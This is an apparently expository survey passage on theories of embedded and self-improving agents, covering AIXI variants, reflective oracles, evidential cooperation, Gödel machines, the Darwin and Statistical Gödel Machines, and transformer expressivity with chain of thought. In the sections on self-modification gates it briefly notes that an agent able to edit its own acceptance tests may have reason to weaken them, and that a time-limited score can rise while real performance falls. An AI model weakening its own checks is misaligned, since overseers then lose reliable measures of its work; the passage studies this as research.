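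Some utility functions have no optimal policy. For example, suppose the agent can press a button once, and pressing it at step t gives a utility of 1 − 1/t. Pressing at step 10 gives 0.9 and pressing at step 100 gives 0.99, so pressing later is always better, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing. Wyeth and Hutter rule out such cases by requiring the utility function to be continuous, which means that a long enough initial part of any history must almost determine its utility. They show that an optimal policy then exists.

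The other difficulty is that some of the programs AIXI uses as hypotheses output a few percepts and then run forever without producing another, and no algorithm can identify all of them in advance. As a result, the probabilities of the possible next percepts may add up to less than 1, for example 0.8. Mathematicians call a probability assignment that can fall short in this way a semimeasure.

The usual reading treats the missing 0.2 as a chance of death, so the utility function must also assign a value to a history that stops there. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability matches a real chance of death. They propose treating it as the agent's ignorance about how to divide the 0.2 among the possible continuations. The agent considers every possible division, and the Choquet integral, a generalisation of the ordinary average, gives the lowest expected utility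 among them.

Whether the missing probability is read as death or as ignorance can change what the agent does. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, action 1 gives a reward of 1 with no risk of ending the interaction, while action 2 gives 2 but has a 50% chance each time of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. Rewards at successive steps are weighted by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so always taking action 1 is worth 1. If the missing probability means death, always taking action 2 is worth 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + …) = 2/3, and the agent takes action 1. If it means ignorance, the agent assumes the worst continuation, which still gives 1 per step because the only possible rewards are 1 and 2. Always taking action 2 is then worth a guaranteed 1 plus an expected 1/3 from the steps that give 2, for a total of 4/3, and the agent takes action 2. If 0 were also a possible reward and none were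 negative, the two readings would give the same value.

The ignorance interpretation also has a computational advantage. Wyeth and Hutter prove that if the utility function is continuous and never negative, and a program can approximate it from below, then a program can also approximate the best achievable Choquet value from below. The estimates of this value only go up and never exceed it, but as with Kolmogorov complexity, nobody can tell how close they are.

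Under the death reading, this can fail if rewards can be negative. Death then spares the agent further losses, so a program may have to lower its estimate when it discovers that a history continues. The theorem is about values, and Wyeth and Hutter say that it does not directly improve on the known limit-computable approximations to AIXI. They also concede that ignorance alone does not justify the rule of assuming the worst, which infra-Bayesian learning theory also uses.

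### Predicting actions along with percepts

The most direct way to embed AIXI is to have its hypotheses predict its actions as well as its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter define joint AIXI, which applies Solomonoff's prior to the combined sequence of actions and percepts. Hypotheses that predicted the agent's last action gain weight, so its reasoning is close to action-evidential decision theory. Researchers usually assumed, without proof, that such an agent would fail.

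Wyeth and Hutter prove that joint AIXI's predictor can fail in one of the simplest possible environments, where the reward equals the action, either 0 or 1. For some sequences of actions, the predictor never reaches the point where it predicts the correct reward with reliably high probability. The probability it assigns to the sequence of rewards shrinks to zero as the sequence grows, whereas the probability assigned by AIXI's own mixture stays above a fixed positive number.

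Missing probability also causes this failure. If the predictions are rescaled at every step to add up to 1, the predictor learns the copying rule and every other deterministic computable environment, whatever the actions. So the original predictor keeps assigning some probability to no reward arriving at all, rather than coming to expect the wrong reward.

The negative result assumes that an adversary picks the actions. Wyeth and Hutter treat actions this way because AIXI is less computable than its hypotheses, so no hypothesis describes how it chooses. They do not know whether joint AIXI would ever produce such a sequence of actions itself, or whether the rescaled version can learn environments that involve chance.

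### The grain-of-truth problem

A prior contains a grain of truth if it gives positive probability to the world the agent is in, including any other agents there. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that Bayesian agents whose priors contain a grain of truth end up close to a Nash equilibrium when they play a known game repeatedly. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. But AIXI's hypotheses don't include AIXI itself, so when two AIXIs interact, neither one's prior contains a grain of truth.

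*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates the difficulty with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. A player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score more if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose each player believes that the other will cooperate until some unknown round, or until somebody defects, and then defect forever. The best reply is a strategy of the same kind, so each player considers the other's actual strategy possible. If the players also consider tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best reply may no longer be among the strategies they consider.

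*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains that adding the missing reply does not solve the problem. The addition changes the other player's beliefs and therefore that player's best reply, which may also be missing. The solution has to be a class of strategies that already contains the best replies to itself.

Leike and colleagues build such a class with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers whether a program outputs 1 with probability greater than p, even if that program queries the oracle itself. A program could query the oracle about which of its own outputs is more likely and then produce the other one. To handle such cases, the oracle is allowed to answer at random when the probability is exactly p. If it gives each answer half the time, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, and neither answer is wrong.

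The class consists of all programs that can consult the oracle. Leike and colleagues prove that, for a very wide range of priors over this class, the best policy also belongs to the class. An agent can therefore have accurate beliefs about a world that contains agents as capable as itself. They also show that some reflective oracle is limit computable, so an ordinary program can approximate the whole construction. Wyeth and Hutter point out that this is a better result than anyone has shown for exact AIXI.

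A grain of truth doesn't guarantee that agents converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium when they don't know the game. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. The first wins if the sides match, and the second wins if they differ. Leike and colleagues give both players the kind of dogmatic priors that can trap AIXI. The first then repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and the second always shows heads. The second player wins a third of the rounds and could win them all by showing the opposite side each time, but never tries. If the players instead use Thompson sampling, which acts on randomly drawn hypotheses, they converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium, though they may still be wrong about situations that never come up.

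### Agents that predict themselves

The agents in the 2016 solution can model their equals, but each still treats its own policy as separate from the world. Meulemans and colleagues remove this separation by making each hypothesis a "universe" that describes the agent and its surroundings together. The agent then predicts its own actions as well as its percepts. If it learns that another agent is similar to it, its own choice becomes evidence about what the other will choose.

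Suppose two such agents play a prisoner's dilemma in which each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Let q be the probability that the other agent makes the same choice, whichever choice that is. The evidential values are

cooperate: 3q

defect: q + 5(1 − q) = 5 − 4q.

Cooperating is better when q is above 5/7, or about 71%. With an exact copy in the same situation, q is 1, so the agent expects a payoff of 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. At q = 0.9 the expected payoffs are 2.7 and 1.4, so it still cooperates. At q = 0.5 they are 1.5 and 3, so it defects. Everitt and colleagues had conceded that their theories miss the case of an exact copy, because the link between the copies is logical and does not appear in a causal graph.

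Solomonoff's prior makes such links plausible before the agent has any evidence. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a universal prior always makes an agent's policy and its environment informative about each other. For example, suppose the agent's policy takes 1,000 bits to write down. If another agent's policy were drawn independently, the chance that it is the same would be about 2^(−1000). But in a program for the whole universe, an instruction to run the same policy again might take only 10 bits, so the chance of a copy would start at about one in a thousand. That is still small, so the agent needs evidence before it treats another agent as a copy of itself.

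Cooperation depends on the evidential rule. A causal agent with the same beliefs would use the same probability p that the other agent cooperates when evaluating both of its options. Defecting would then be worth 1 + 4p and cooperating 3p, so the agent would defect even against an exact copy. Anyone who rejects evidential reasoning because of the kitten example has the same reason to reject it here.

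It also depends on what the agent believes would happen if it defected. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents converge to an approximate *subjective* embedded equilibrium, in which each agent does best according to its own beliefs about how its choices are linked to those of others. They need additional conditions to prove convergence to an embedded equilibrium, which depends on the real similarities between agents. For example, if two agents have always cooperated, each might be facing a copy of itself or an agent that always cooperates. In the second case, defecting would give it a payoff of 5. More rounds of cooperation don't help it tell the two cases apart, so its choice may depend on its prior.

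The convergence proof also needs a grain of truth. To provide one, Meulemans and colleagues construct an alternative to the reflective oracle, the Reflective Universal Inductor, which can make predictions about universes containing agents that use it. They prove that it exists, but it is an idealised predictor whose hypotheses include every computable universe.

An agent physically inside its world has much less capacity than the inductor requires. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) models the agent as a machine running inside a larger computation, such as Conway's Game of Life, a grid in which simple local rules switch cells on and off. The agent occupies a finite part of an unbounded grid, so the environment always has more capacity than it does. The paper gives the agent the goal of behaving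 in ways that are increasingly complex but still predictable from its own experience, and shows that any agent that stops learning falls short of this goal. A finite agent could at best approximate the inductor, and the convergence theorem does not establish whether an approximation would still cooperate.

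## Gödel machines and other agents that rewrite themselves

The agents described so far learn about the world, but they never change the rule by which they learn and choose. A Gödel machine can replace any part of its own program, including the part that decides on replacements, once it has proved that doing so will increase its expected utility. Schmidhuber (2003) proposed the design in *Gödel Machines* and named it after Kurt Gödel, the logician who showed in 1931 how a formal system can contain statements about itself.

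### Rewriting by proof

A Gödel machine starts with two programs that share its computing time. One, the problem solver, interacts with the environment and can be any existing method, however poor. The other, the proof searcher, looks for a new program, which Schmidhuber calls a switchprog, together with a proof that running it would be better than continuing without it.

The proofs start from axioms that the designer supplies. The axioms describe how each hardware instruction changes the machine's memory, how rewards and computing costs add up, how the environment may behave, what the memory contained at the start, and which utility function the machine should maximise. The starting memory can include the machine's own program without circularity, because a program can print its own text. The axioms about the environment can be weak, for example that it follows some computable probability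 distribution.

Before any rewrite, the searcher must prove a target theorem of the form

u(switch at time t) > u(do not switch at time t),

where u is the reward the machine can expect from time t until the end of its life. Checking the proof takes time, so t lies slightly in the future. If the check finishes before t, the machine waits until then and hands control to the switchprog, which may overwrite the solver, the proof searcher or both.

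Schmidhuber gives a case in which the proof is short. The solver is AIXItl, the version of AIXI with limited computation, which begins with a long search for proofs. The environment gives a reward for every press of a lever. Suppose the machine runs for a million steps and AIXItl's search would take 900,000 of them. Continuing the search yields at most 100,000 units of reward, while pressing the lever from the start yields nearly a million. The machine only has to prove which total is larger, without calculating either exactly.

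### What the optimality theorem covers

Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem shows, in a limited sense, that a Gödel machine does not miss a better rewrite by accepting the first improvement it finds. If the axioms are consistent, every rewrite the machine carries out has a higher utility than waiting for the proof searcher to produce a different one.

The right-hand side of the target theorem is the value of not switching. A machine that does not switch goes on searching, so this value already includes any better rewrite it would find later. Suppose the current solver would earn 100 units over the rest of the machine's life, and a switchprog would earn 120 but delete the proof searcher. If further searching would lead to a rewrite worth 150, then not switching is worth 150. The target theorem for the switchprog is therefore false, and a machine with true axioms cannot prove it.

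"Globally optimal" is therefore relative to what this particular searcher would find and prove in the time left, and a much better program may exist that it would never reach. The result is also relative to the utility function, so a machine with a badly chosen goal gets better at pursuing that goal. Finally, the result depends on the axioms, which can be consistent and still wrong. If they describe a broken sensor as working, for example, the machine's proofs may not hold in its actual environment.

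The theorem also does not guarantee that any rewrite will happen. It holds trivially for a machine that never proves a target theorem and so keeps its initial solver permanently.

The search time depends on Schmidhuber's initial searcher, which tests short programs that generate proofs. Each program's share of the time equals its probability under a fixed prior, and longer programs are less probable. The search is optimal up to a constant factor, but that factor is one divided by the probability of the program that produces the proof. With 16 equally likely instructions, a program of 20 instructions has a probability of 16^(−20), or about 10^(−24). If it needs a million steps to produce its proof, the searcher may need about 10^30. At 10^18 steps a second, that would take roughly 40,000 years. The machine could shorten the search by rewriting its own searcher, but it would first have to find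 a proof in favour of the rewrite.

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) show in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that a machine with a fixed, sound proof system misses infinitely many improvements because it cannot prove them. They score a program 1 if it outputs 1 on a certain input, and 0 otherwise. To prove that program q improves on program p, the machine has to show that q outputs 1, which it can do by running q, and that p never does. If p runs forever, running it cannot show this, and no sound proof system can prove it for every such p.

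Schmidhuber was not worried by limits of this kind because, he wrote, "humans cannot do much either" where no proof exists. But people often adopt changes without proof because they have tried them and seen good results.

### Trusting a successor

Löb's theorem creates a further difficulty for an agent that acts only on proofs. It states that if a formal theory T includes basic arithmetic and can prove "if T proves P, then P is true", then T can also prove P. A consistent theory therefore can prove this implication only for statements P that it can also prove, and not for statements in general.

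A controller might open a valve only when it has a proof in T that opening it is safe. It could hand over to a faster successor that applies the same rule and theory to valves the controller has never seen. The controller can prove that its successor will open a valve only if T proves this safe. To conclude that the opening will be safe, it also needs to prove that whatever T proves safe is in fact safe, and it cannot do this in T. The controller would have to prove the safety of every future opening itself, which removes the point of having a faster successor.

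A controller that uses a stronger theory can approve a successor that uses a weaker one. Starting from a theory T, let T₁ be T plus the assumption that everything T proves is true, let T₂ make the same assumption about T₁, and so on. A controller that uses T₁₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉, which can approve one that uses T₈. After ten handovers the chain reaches T, and a controller that uses T cannot approve a successor that also uses T. Letting a theory assume that its *own* proofs are all true doesn't help, because by Löb's theorem it could then prove every statement, including false ones. Moser and colleagues cite 2013 work by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff on this obstacle, and describe the research that followed as a search for agents that can reason about their successors without becoming either inconsistent or too conservative.

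A Gödel machine faces the obstacle when a rewrite leaves a proof searcher in place. Schmidhuber expected that it might be easy to justify doubling the speed of part of the searcher. The machine can probably prove that the faster searcher finds the same theorems sooner. But to conclude that this will raise its utility, it also has to prove that acting on those theorems will help, which requires proving that what its own axioms imply is true. Löb's theorem suggests that many rewrites of the searcher will therefore be hard to justify, though a switchprog that deletes the searcher and presses a lever avoids the problem. This doesn't contradict the optimality theorem, which covers only rewrites that the machine has justified.

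Nobody has built a full Gödel machine. A designer would have to deal with the computation the search requires and the Löb obstacle, and would also need axioms from which useful facts about a real environment follow. Finding such axioms looks hopeless for current AI systems, since nobody can prove how a large neural network will respond to a new tool or a reworded instruction. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in the preprint *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, find that practical self-improving systems now use benchmarks or statistical estimates in place of proof.

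### Darwin Gödel Machine: tests in place of proofs

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) keep the idea of an agent that edits its own code, but judge each edit by how well the new agent does on programming tasks. The agent is a Python program built around a language model. It can change its tools and workflow, but the model stays frozen.

The process starts with a simple agent that has two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or replacing whole files. In each of 80 rounds, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark runs, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code. A new agent that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

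Keeping weaker agents helps keep the search from getting stuck. The best agent's lineage includes two edits that lowered the score, at rounds 4 and 56. A Gödel machine would have made such edits only if it could prove in advance that they would lead to better results later.

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of repair tasks from real software projects, the score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. A drop like the one from 38.0% to 30.7% is expected when a search keeps the best of many noisy scores. The 50.0% may be inflated for the same reason, because it also comes from a subset of tasks used in the search.

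The improvements were ones a human engineer might make. The best agents could edit single lines instead of whole files, and could try a task several times and have a model choose among the attempts. The improvements also carried over to another model and another benchmark. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the first agent's score, although the search had never used that benchmark.

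Zhang and colleagues also tested two reduced versions, both of which ended below the full system. In the first, the original agent, rather than its improved successors, wrote every modification, and progress soon levelled off. In the second, each agent built only on the latest version, with no archive, and one bad edit made later progress harder.

Zhang and colleagues chose SWE-bench Verified because human reviewers had removed the unsolvable tasks from it. OpenAI released this version in 2024 but stopped using it to measure coding ability in February 2026, after finding that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. It also audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. These flaws affect both the first agent and the evolved one, so they cast more doubt on the evolved agent's score of 50% than on its improvement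 over the first agent.

The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites less of itself than its name suggests, because the benchmark and the rules for keeping the archive and choosing parents are fixed. Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that gets better at programming tasks also gets better at improving itself, since editing its own code is a programming task. This assumption is plausible, and experiments with reduced versions of the system give it some support, but no theorem establishes where the process leads.

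### Statistical Gödel Machine: a lifetime error budget

An agent that judges its edits by noisy scores will sometimes accept a useless one, and the risk grows with the number of useless edits it tests. If each test has a 5% chance of passing a useless edit and the tests are independent, an agent that tries 40 useless edits has an 87% chance of accepting at least one.

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in the preprint *Statistical Gödel Machines*, limit this risk over the agent's whole life. They fix a total risk δ and give the k-th test an allowance αₖ, the highest permitted chance of accepting a change that brings no improvement. The allowances may never add up to more than δ. The chance of making at least one error is at most the sum of the chances of the individual errors, so the probability that the agent ever accepts a change that brings no improvement is at most δ. This holds even if earlier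 results influence what the agent tries next, provided each test is valid for the candidate it examines.

One possible schedule is

αₖ = δ × 6/(π²k²),

which adds up to exactly δ because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6. The table shows the allowances for a lifetime risk of 5%. The last column gives the number of test cases that guarantees a 90% chance of accepting a real gain of 5 percentage points, using a simple test from the paper.

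| Test | Allowance | Total spent so far | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3.0% | 3.0% | 9,200 |
| 2nd | 0.76% | 3.8% | 11,100 |
| 10th | 0.03% | 4.7% | 15,200 |
| 100th | 0.0003% | 4.97% | 20,700 |

Failed tests use up their allowance too, so an agent on its tenth test may have accepted only one or two changes. The data needed per test grows slowly but is large from the start. The Darwin Gödel Machine never evaluated an agent on more than 200 tasks during its search. Under this simple test, even a gain of 30 points would need about 255 tasks for the same guarantee, though sharper tests need fewer.

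In one experiment, Wu and colleagues had a program adjust its own settings for a numerical calculation. When it accepted any change that looked good on eight examples, 76.5% of 2,000 runs included at least one change that brought no improvement. With a lifetime error budget, no run did, and the final success rate rose from 75.8% to 77.7%, but the program needed about nine times as many evaluations. A plain 5% error limit on each test, with no lifetime budget, also kept such changes out of every run and needed slightly fewer evaluations than the budget did.

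Results were similarly mixed in simulations with random changes. The budget cut the share of runs with an error from 3–4% to about 0.2%. But nearly all the errors it prevented were changes with no effect, which do little harm, and the stricter tests also rejected useful changes. The agent with the budget scored lower in all four settings.

Wu and colleagues also tried the method on an image classifier. They accepted a change to its training that raised accuracy by about 12 points, then continued from the improved model. The next candidate had gained 0.4 points in development, but the test rejected it because, on 25,000 fresh draws, it got 401 images right that the current model got wrong and 405 wrong that the current model got right.

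This guarantee is much weaker than Schmidhuber's. It covers one fixed measure of performance, and doesn't address whether the agent might find something better by searching longer. An agent that rejects every change satisfies it. The agent is also not allowed to alter the tests, their data or the record of the budget, whereas a Gödel machine may rewrite its own proof searcher. Wu and colleagues also prove that if there is a fixed limit on how strongly any single test can favour a change, the expected number of accepted changes is finite, however long the agent runs.

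### What rewriting can add to an agent's reach

Python can express any computable procedure, so an agent written in it could in principle rewrite itself into any program. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) shows that rewriting itself does not let the agent solve problems that were uncomputable before. The paper is a May 2026 preprint with no record of peer review, but this result rests on classical ones.

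Lu considers an agent with access to certain outside resources, such as a database, and a family of yes/no questions. The agent may rewrite its solver, its tests and its method of improvement any number of times. If this process always ends with the right answer, then a fixed program with the same resources can answer the same questions by simulating the agent step by step and treating its changing code as data. Rewriting therefore cannot produce an agent that decides, for every program, whether that program halts.

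Consulting a language model doesn't expand what the agent can compute. A model that runs on a computer with a time limit is itself computable, so the agent could simulate it. Only a resource with uncomputable information could expand what the agent can compute.

The theorem does not limit practical gains. A rewrite that cut AIXItl's time per action from billions of years to one second would not change which problems are computable. An agent can also store answers and find faster methods indefinitely.

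Lu's experiments show why the gains from self-revision need measuring. Agents learned unknown rules by questioning a teacher, and Lu recorded the average share of inputs whose answers they could guarantee while still learning. After different inputs became common, an agent that revised how it chose questions averaged 50%, compared with 9% for one that kept its old method. But a simple greedy rule that needed no revision averaged 53% and examined far fewer samples (768 per task, compared with 49,920).

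### When learning survives a rewrite

An agent that changes what kinds of rules it can learn may fit its data better but predict worse. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) illustrates this with an agent that uses a polynomial to separate two kinds of points on a line, and raises the polynomial's degree whenever that seems to help. If the agent is given 20 points labelled by coin tosses, it can fit all of them by degree 19, but it will still be right only half the time on new points labelled the same way.

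The VC dimension measures the capacity of a class of yes/no rules as the largest number of examples that the class can label in every possible way. For polynomials of degree d on a line, it is d + 1. Wang and colleagues consider the set of all rules an agent could ever reach under its own policy for accepting changes. They prove that a guarantee of learning from any source of data survives self-modification if and only if this set has a finite VC dimension.

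Keeping each stage simple doesn't by itself limit the rules that a self-modifying agent can reach. A class with a single rule has VC dimension 0, but an agent that can move from one single-rule class to another without limit may reach every rule. Changes that only affect how the agent searches a fixed class, such as a different training algorithm, don't change the class's capacity.

For an agent on a real computer, the condition is easy to meet and may mean little. If the agent's code is limited to one megabyte and everything else about it is fixed, its VC dimension is finite, at most about 8 million, but guaranteeing performance within 10 percentage points of the best reachable rule would take hundreds of millions of examples. The result also concerns the worst case over all sources of data. Large neural networks have enormous capacity by this measure and often generalise well, and the Darwin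 Gödel Machine's agents also generalised well from one benchmark to another.

Wang and colleagues turn the condition into a rule that accepts a new version only if it stays within a family whose capacity K is fixed in advance and reduces the error on n validation examples by more than 2ε + τ. Here τ is the smallest improvement worth having, and ε is of order √((K + log(1/δ))/n), where δ is the accepted risk of failure. For K = 100 and a 5% risk, leaving out constant factors, ε is about 0.10 with 10,000 examples and 0.01 with a million, so the error must fall by more than 20 percentage points in the first case and more than 2 in the second.

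This strictness lets the agent use the same validation examples for any number of changes, because ε covers every rule in the family at once. Wu and colleagues' method needs fresh draws for each test. But the agent must also be unable to edit the gates. Wang and colleagues note that an agent that can edit them may have a reason to weaken them, and they do not claim to have solved this problem.

### Whether a gate can recognise improvement

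Moser and colleagues ask whether any automatic gate could approve all real improvements and nothing else. Their paper came out in October 2026 and has no record of peer review, but it comes with a computer-checked version of its three main theorems.

If candidates have no limit on their running time, no gate that always reaches a decision can accept every improvement and reject every other candidate. Suppose the current agent has a score of 0, and build a candidate that runs the gate on itself. If the gate would accept it, the candidate outputs 0, so accepting it is a mistake. If the gate would reject it, the candidate outputs 1, so rejecting it misses an improvement. The result also holds for gates that make random choices but must keep their chance of error below a third, and for gates that only have to find one improvement in a list. A gate can easily meet either half of the requirement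 alone, by accepting everything or rejecting everything.

Suppose the score counts only answers that arrive within T steps, and the gate, which decides whether to accept a rewrite, examines a fixed number of candidates. The gate can then run every candidate, accept only one that scores higher than the current program, and always find one if it exists. A candidate that runs the gate before answering no longer causes a problem, because running the gate takes more than T steps and the answer arrives too late to count.

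The guarantee then applies to the time-limited score, which can rise while real performance falls. In an example by Moser and colleagues, the agent initially solves all ten tasks correctly, but too slowly to count, so its time-limited score is 0 and its true score is 10. Each update makes the agent fast enough on one task but causes it to fail another. The update still meets the gate's criterion for acceptance because it raises the time-limited score. After five updates, that score has risen to 5 and the true score has fallen to 5.

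This example involves no attempt to deceive the gate and no self-referential program. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer time limit, which would reveal the slow correct answers that the updates destroyed. They leave open how fast the two scores could diverge if the agent adapted to the schedule of these evaluations.

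## Transformers with chain of thought

The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites the program around a language model but does not change the model. That model is a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models. What a transformer can compute depends heavily on whether it can write intermediate text, known as a chain of thought, before it answers.

### One pass through the network

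A transformer takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and converts each into a vector, a list of numbers that usually also encodes the token's position. The vectors go through a fixed number of layers. Each layer starts with attention, which compares each vector with those at other positions, turns the comparison scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses them to update the vector with a weighted average of information from the other positions. A small network then transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, the model outputs one token, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process.

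A longer input makes this computation wider but not deeper, because each layer handles all positions at once and the number of layers is fixed.

Computations of this shape correspond to circuits, which are networks of logic gates without loops. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. The class TC⁰ contains the yes/no problems that circuits with constant depth and polynomially many gates can solve. The gates are AND, OR, NOT and majority, which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. All except NOT can have any number of inputs.

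*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes why a single pass falls inside TC⁰. A small circuit can replace each part of a layer. The hardest part is the attention average, which combines n numbers, but majority gates can compute it at constant depth if each number has about log n bits. If one layer takes 20 levels of gates, an 80-layer network takes 1,600, regardless of input length.

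The log n bits of precision are an assumption, and they come to 18 bits for an input of 262,144 tokens. If the precision stays constant while inputs grow, a model cannot spread its attention evenly, because a weight of 1/n eventually rounds to zero. A single pass then falls inside AC⁰, which is TC⁰ without the majority gates. Limits on AC⁰ can be proved without relying on a conjecture. For example, *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (Chukhin, 2026) cites the classic result that such circuits need exponentially many gates to tell whether a string has an odd number of ones. So a constant-precision transformer provably cannot do this in one pass for strings of every length.

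### Composing permutations of five objects

Suppose five objects stand in a row, ABCDE, and the task is to work out their final order after a long list of instructions rearranges them. "Swap the first two" gives BACDE, and "move the last to the front" then gives EBACD. The same two instructions in the opposite order give AEBCD.

Some lists of instructions can be worked out without following each step in turn. If every instruction moves the whole row a number of places round a circle, only the total matters, and a TC⁰ circuit can add up n small numbers. Rearrangements of three or four objects break down into pieces of this kind, so constant depth is enough for them too, but rearrangements of five objects don't break down this way.

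A circuit can still process the list in parallel by merging instructions in pairs. It merges instructions 1 and 2 into a single rearrangement, 3 and 4 into another, and so on, then merges the results in pairs until one remains. A list of 1,000 takes 10 rounds and a list of a million takes 20. For n instructions, the depth grows with log n, which puts the problem in NC¹, the class of problems solvable by circuits of that depth whose gates have a bounded number of inputs.

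David Barrington proved in 1986 that composing such lists is complete for NC¹, meaning that every problem in NC¹ can be translated into it. If TC⁰ circuits could compose these lists, they could therefore solve every problem in NC¹, and the two classes would be equal. Most researchers believe the classes differ, but nobody has proved it.

With a chain of thought, the model can write down the current row after each instruction. To produce the next row, it only has to find the last row it wrote and the next instruction, then combine them. There are 120 possible rows and 120 possible rearrangements, so a table of 14,400 entries covers every combination, however long the list is. A list of 1,000 instructions takes 1,000 of these easy steps.

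The limit on a single pass concerns how the number of layers needed grows with the length of the list, so it may never matter for lists of practical length. If each layer can carry out one round of merging, 18 layers are enough for a list of 262,144 instructions. This does not show that training produces such layers.

### How much a longer chain adds

A transformer that writes a chain of thought of only about log n steps, where n is the input length, stays inside TC⁰. With a fixed vocabulary, that many steps allow only polynomially many different texts. For example, two tokens and ten steps allow 1,024. A circuit can check all the texts in parallel and keep the one in which every token is what the model would have written.

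The table gives the main results that Kolaitis and Sengupta collect. Softmax attention, the usual kind, gives every position some weight. Averaging hard attention, a simplification that theorists use, gives equal weight to the positions with the highest score and none to the rest. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time.

| Steps | Attention and precision | What the model can do | What a gain over one pass depends on |
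|---|---|---|---|
| about log n | softmax, about log n bits | only problems in TC⁰ | no gain |
| about n | averaging hard, about log n bits | all linear-time problems, none beyond quadratic time | TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ is enough |
| polynomial in n | averaging hard, about log n bits | exactly P | TC⁰ ≠ P |
| unbounded | averaging hard, unlimited precision | simulate any Turing machine | nothing unproved |
| unbounded | softmax, about log n bits | simulate any Turing machine | nothing unproved |

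A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer. It has a finite set of internal states and a head that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. To simulate one, the transformer writes a token for each step, recording the new state, the symbol written and the direction the head moved. Finding the symbol now under the head is difficult because the transformer has no tape.

The transformer can reconstruct the head's position and the symbol under it from its own text. Suppose the head starts at square 0 and moves right, right and left. The moves add up to +1, so the head is at square 1. It was last there at the second step, so the symbol under it is the one the machine wrote then. Attention can compute the sum as an average over past moves. After 1,000 moves, averages can differ by as little as a thousandth or two, so the model needs roughly 10 bits of precision to tell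 them apart. This is why the required precision grows with log n, where n is the number of moves.

The transformer must generate one token for every machine step it simulates. An algorithm that takes n² steps would therefore need 100 million tokens for an input of size 10,000. A real model's context window, the longest sequence it can process, is much shorter; Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example. A model with a fixed window and fixed precision has only finitely many possible contexts, so it is not literally equivalent to a Turing machine.

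Small changes to the assumptions can remove the gain. *Encoder–Decoder Transformers* (Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues, 2026) studies models with softmax attention, fixed precision and no encoding of position. One part of the network processes the input and another generates the output. The paper proves that whether such a model accepts an input depends only on how often each token occurs, counted up to some fixed limit. The model can recognise inputs with exactly five A's, but not inputs with more A's than B's. Since it ignores the order of the input, it cannot compose a list of permutations, however much it writes. If it never stops writing, its output eventually repeats a loop in which no token appears twice.

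### Latent thought

A model can also repeat its computation without generating tokens, by feeding its internal vectors back into itself. This is called latent thought. A looped transformer sends all the vectors through the same layers again, while a design called Coconut uses the final vector as the next input in place of a token.

*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) represents a computation as a graph of small operations. A chain of thought performs these operations one at a time, so its length grows with their number. Latent thought can perform all operations at the same level together, so it needs only as many rounds as the graph has levels. For example, merging 1,024 permutations in pairs takes 1,023 operations but only 10 levels.

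More generally, Xu and Sato prove that about log n rounds of latent thought are enough to solve every problem in TC¹, which is defined like TC⁰ but allows circuits with depth of order log n. With the same number of chain-of-thought steps, a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰. Latent thought therefore has an advantage here only if TC⁰ ≠ TC¹, which is another unproved conjecture. The theorem assumes numbers of about log n bits and vectors whose length may grow polynomially with the input, and it allows a different network for each input length.

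The experiments fit the theory. On lists of 64 permutations, a looped transformer scored 0.8% with four rounds and 100% with six, the number of rounds that pairwise merging takes. A model with a chain of thought scored 0.8% with 16 steps and 100% with 32. Random guessing among 120 permutations would score about 0.8%. On arithmetic expressions, the looped transformer scored 99.4% with four rounds, while chain of thought scored 82.5% with 64 steps. But chain of thought did better on the edit distance between two strings, scoring 94.8% with 64 steps, while the looped transformer scored 90.7% with eight rounds.

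Comparing the number of rounds in latent thought with the number of steps in chain of thought favors latent thought, because each round recomputes every position while each step adds a single token. Xu and Sato argue that the waiting time is still comparable, since a round makes better use of parallel hardware.

Chain of thought has an advantage over latent thought where randomness helps. A model that picks its tokens at random can use them as a source of randomness, so it can estimate by sampling how many solutions a problem has. Latent thought, as Xu and Sato define it, is deterministic until it outputs a token. They prove that a chain of thought can approximate some counts that latent thought cannot, assuming that some counting problems have fast randomised approximations but no fast deterministic ones. This assumption is also unproved. The advantage might disappear if a designer fed random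 numbers into the latent computation, which their definition does not include.

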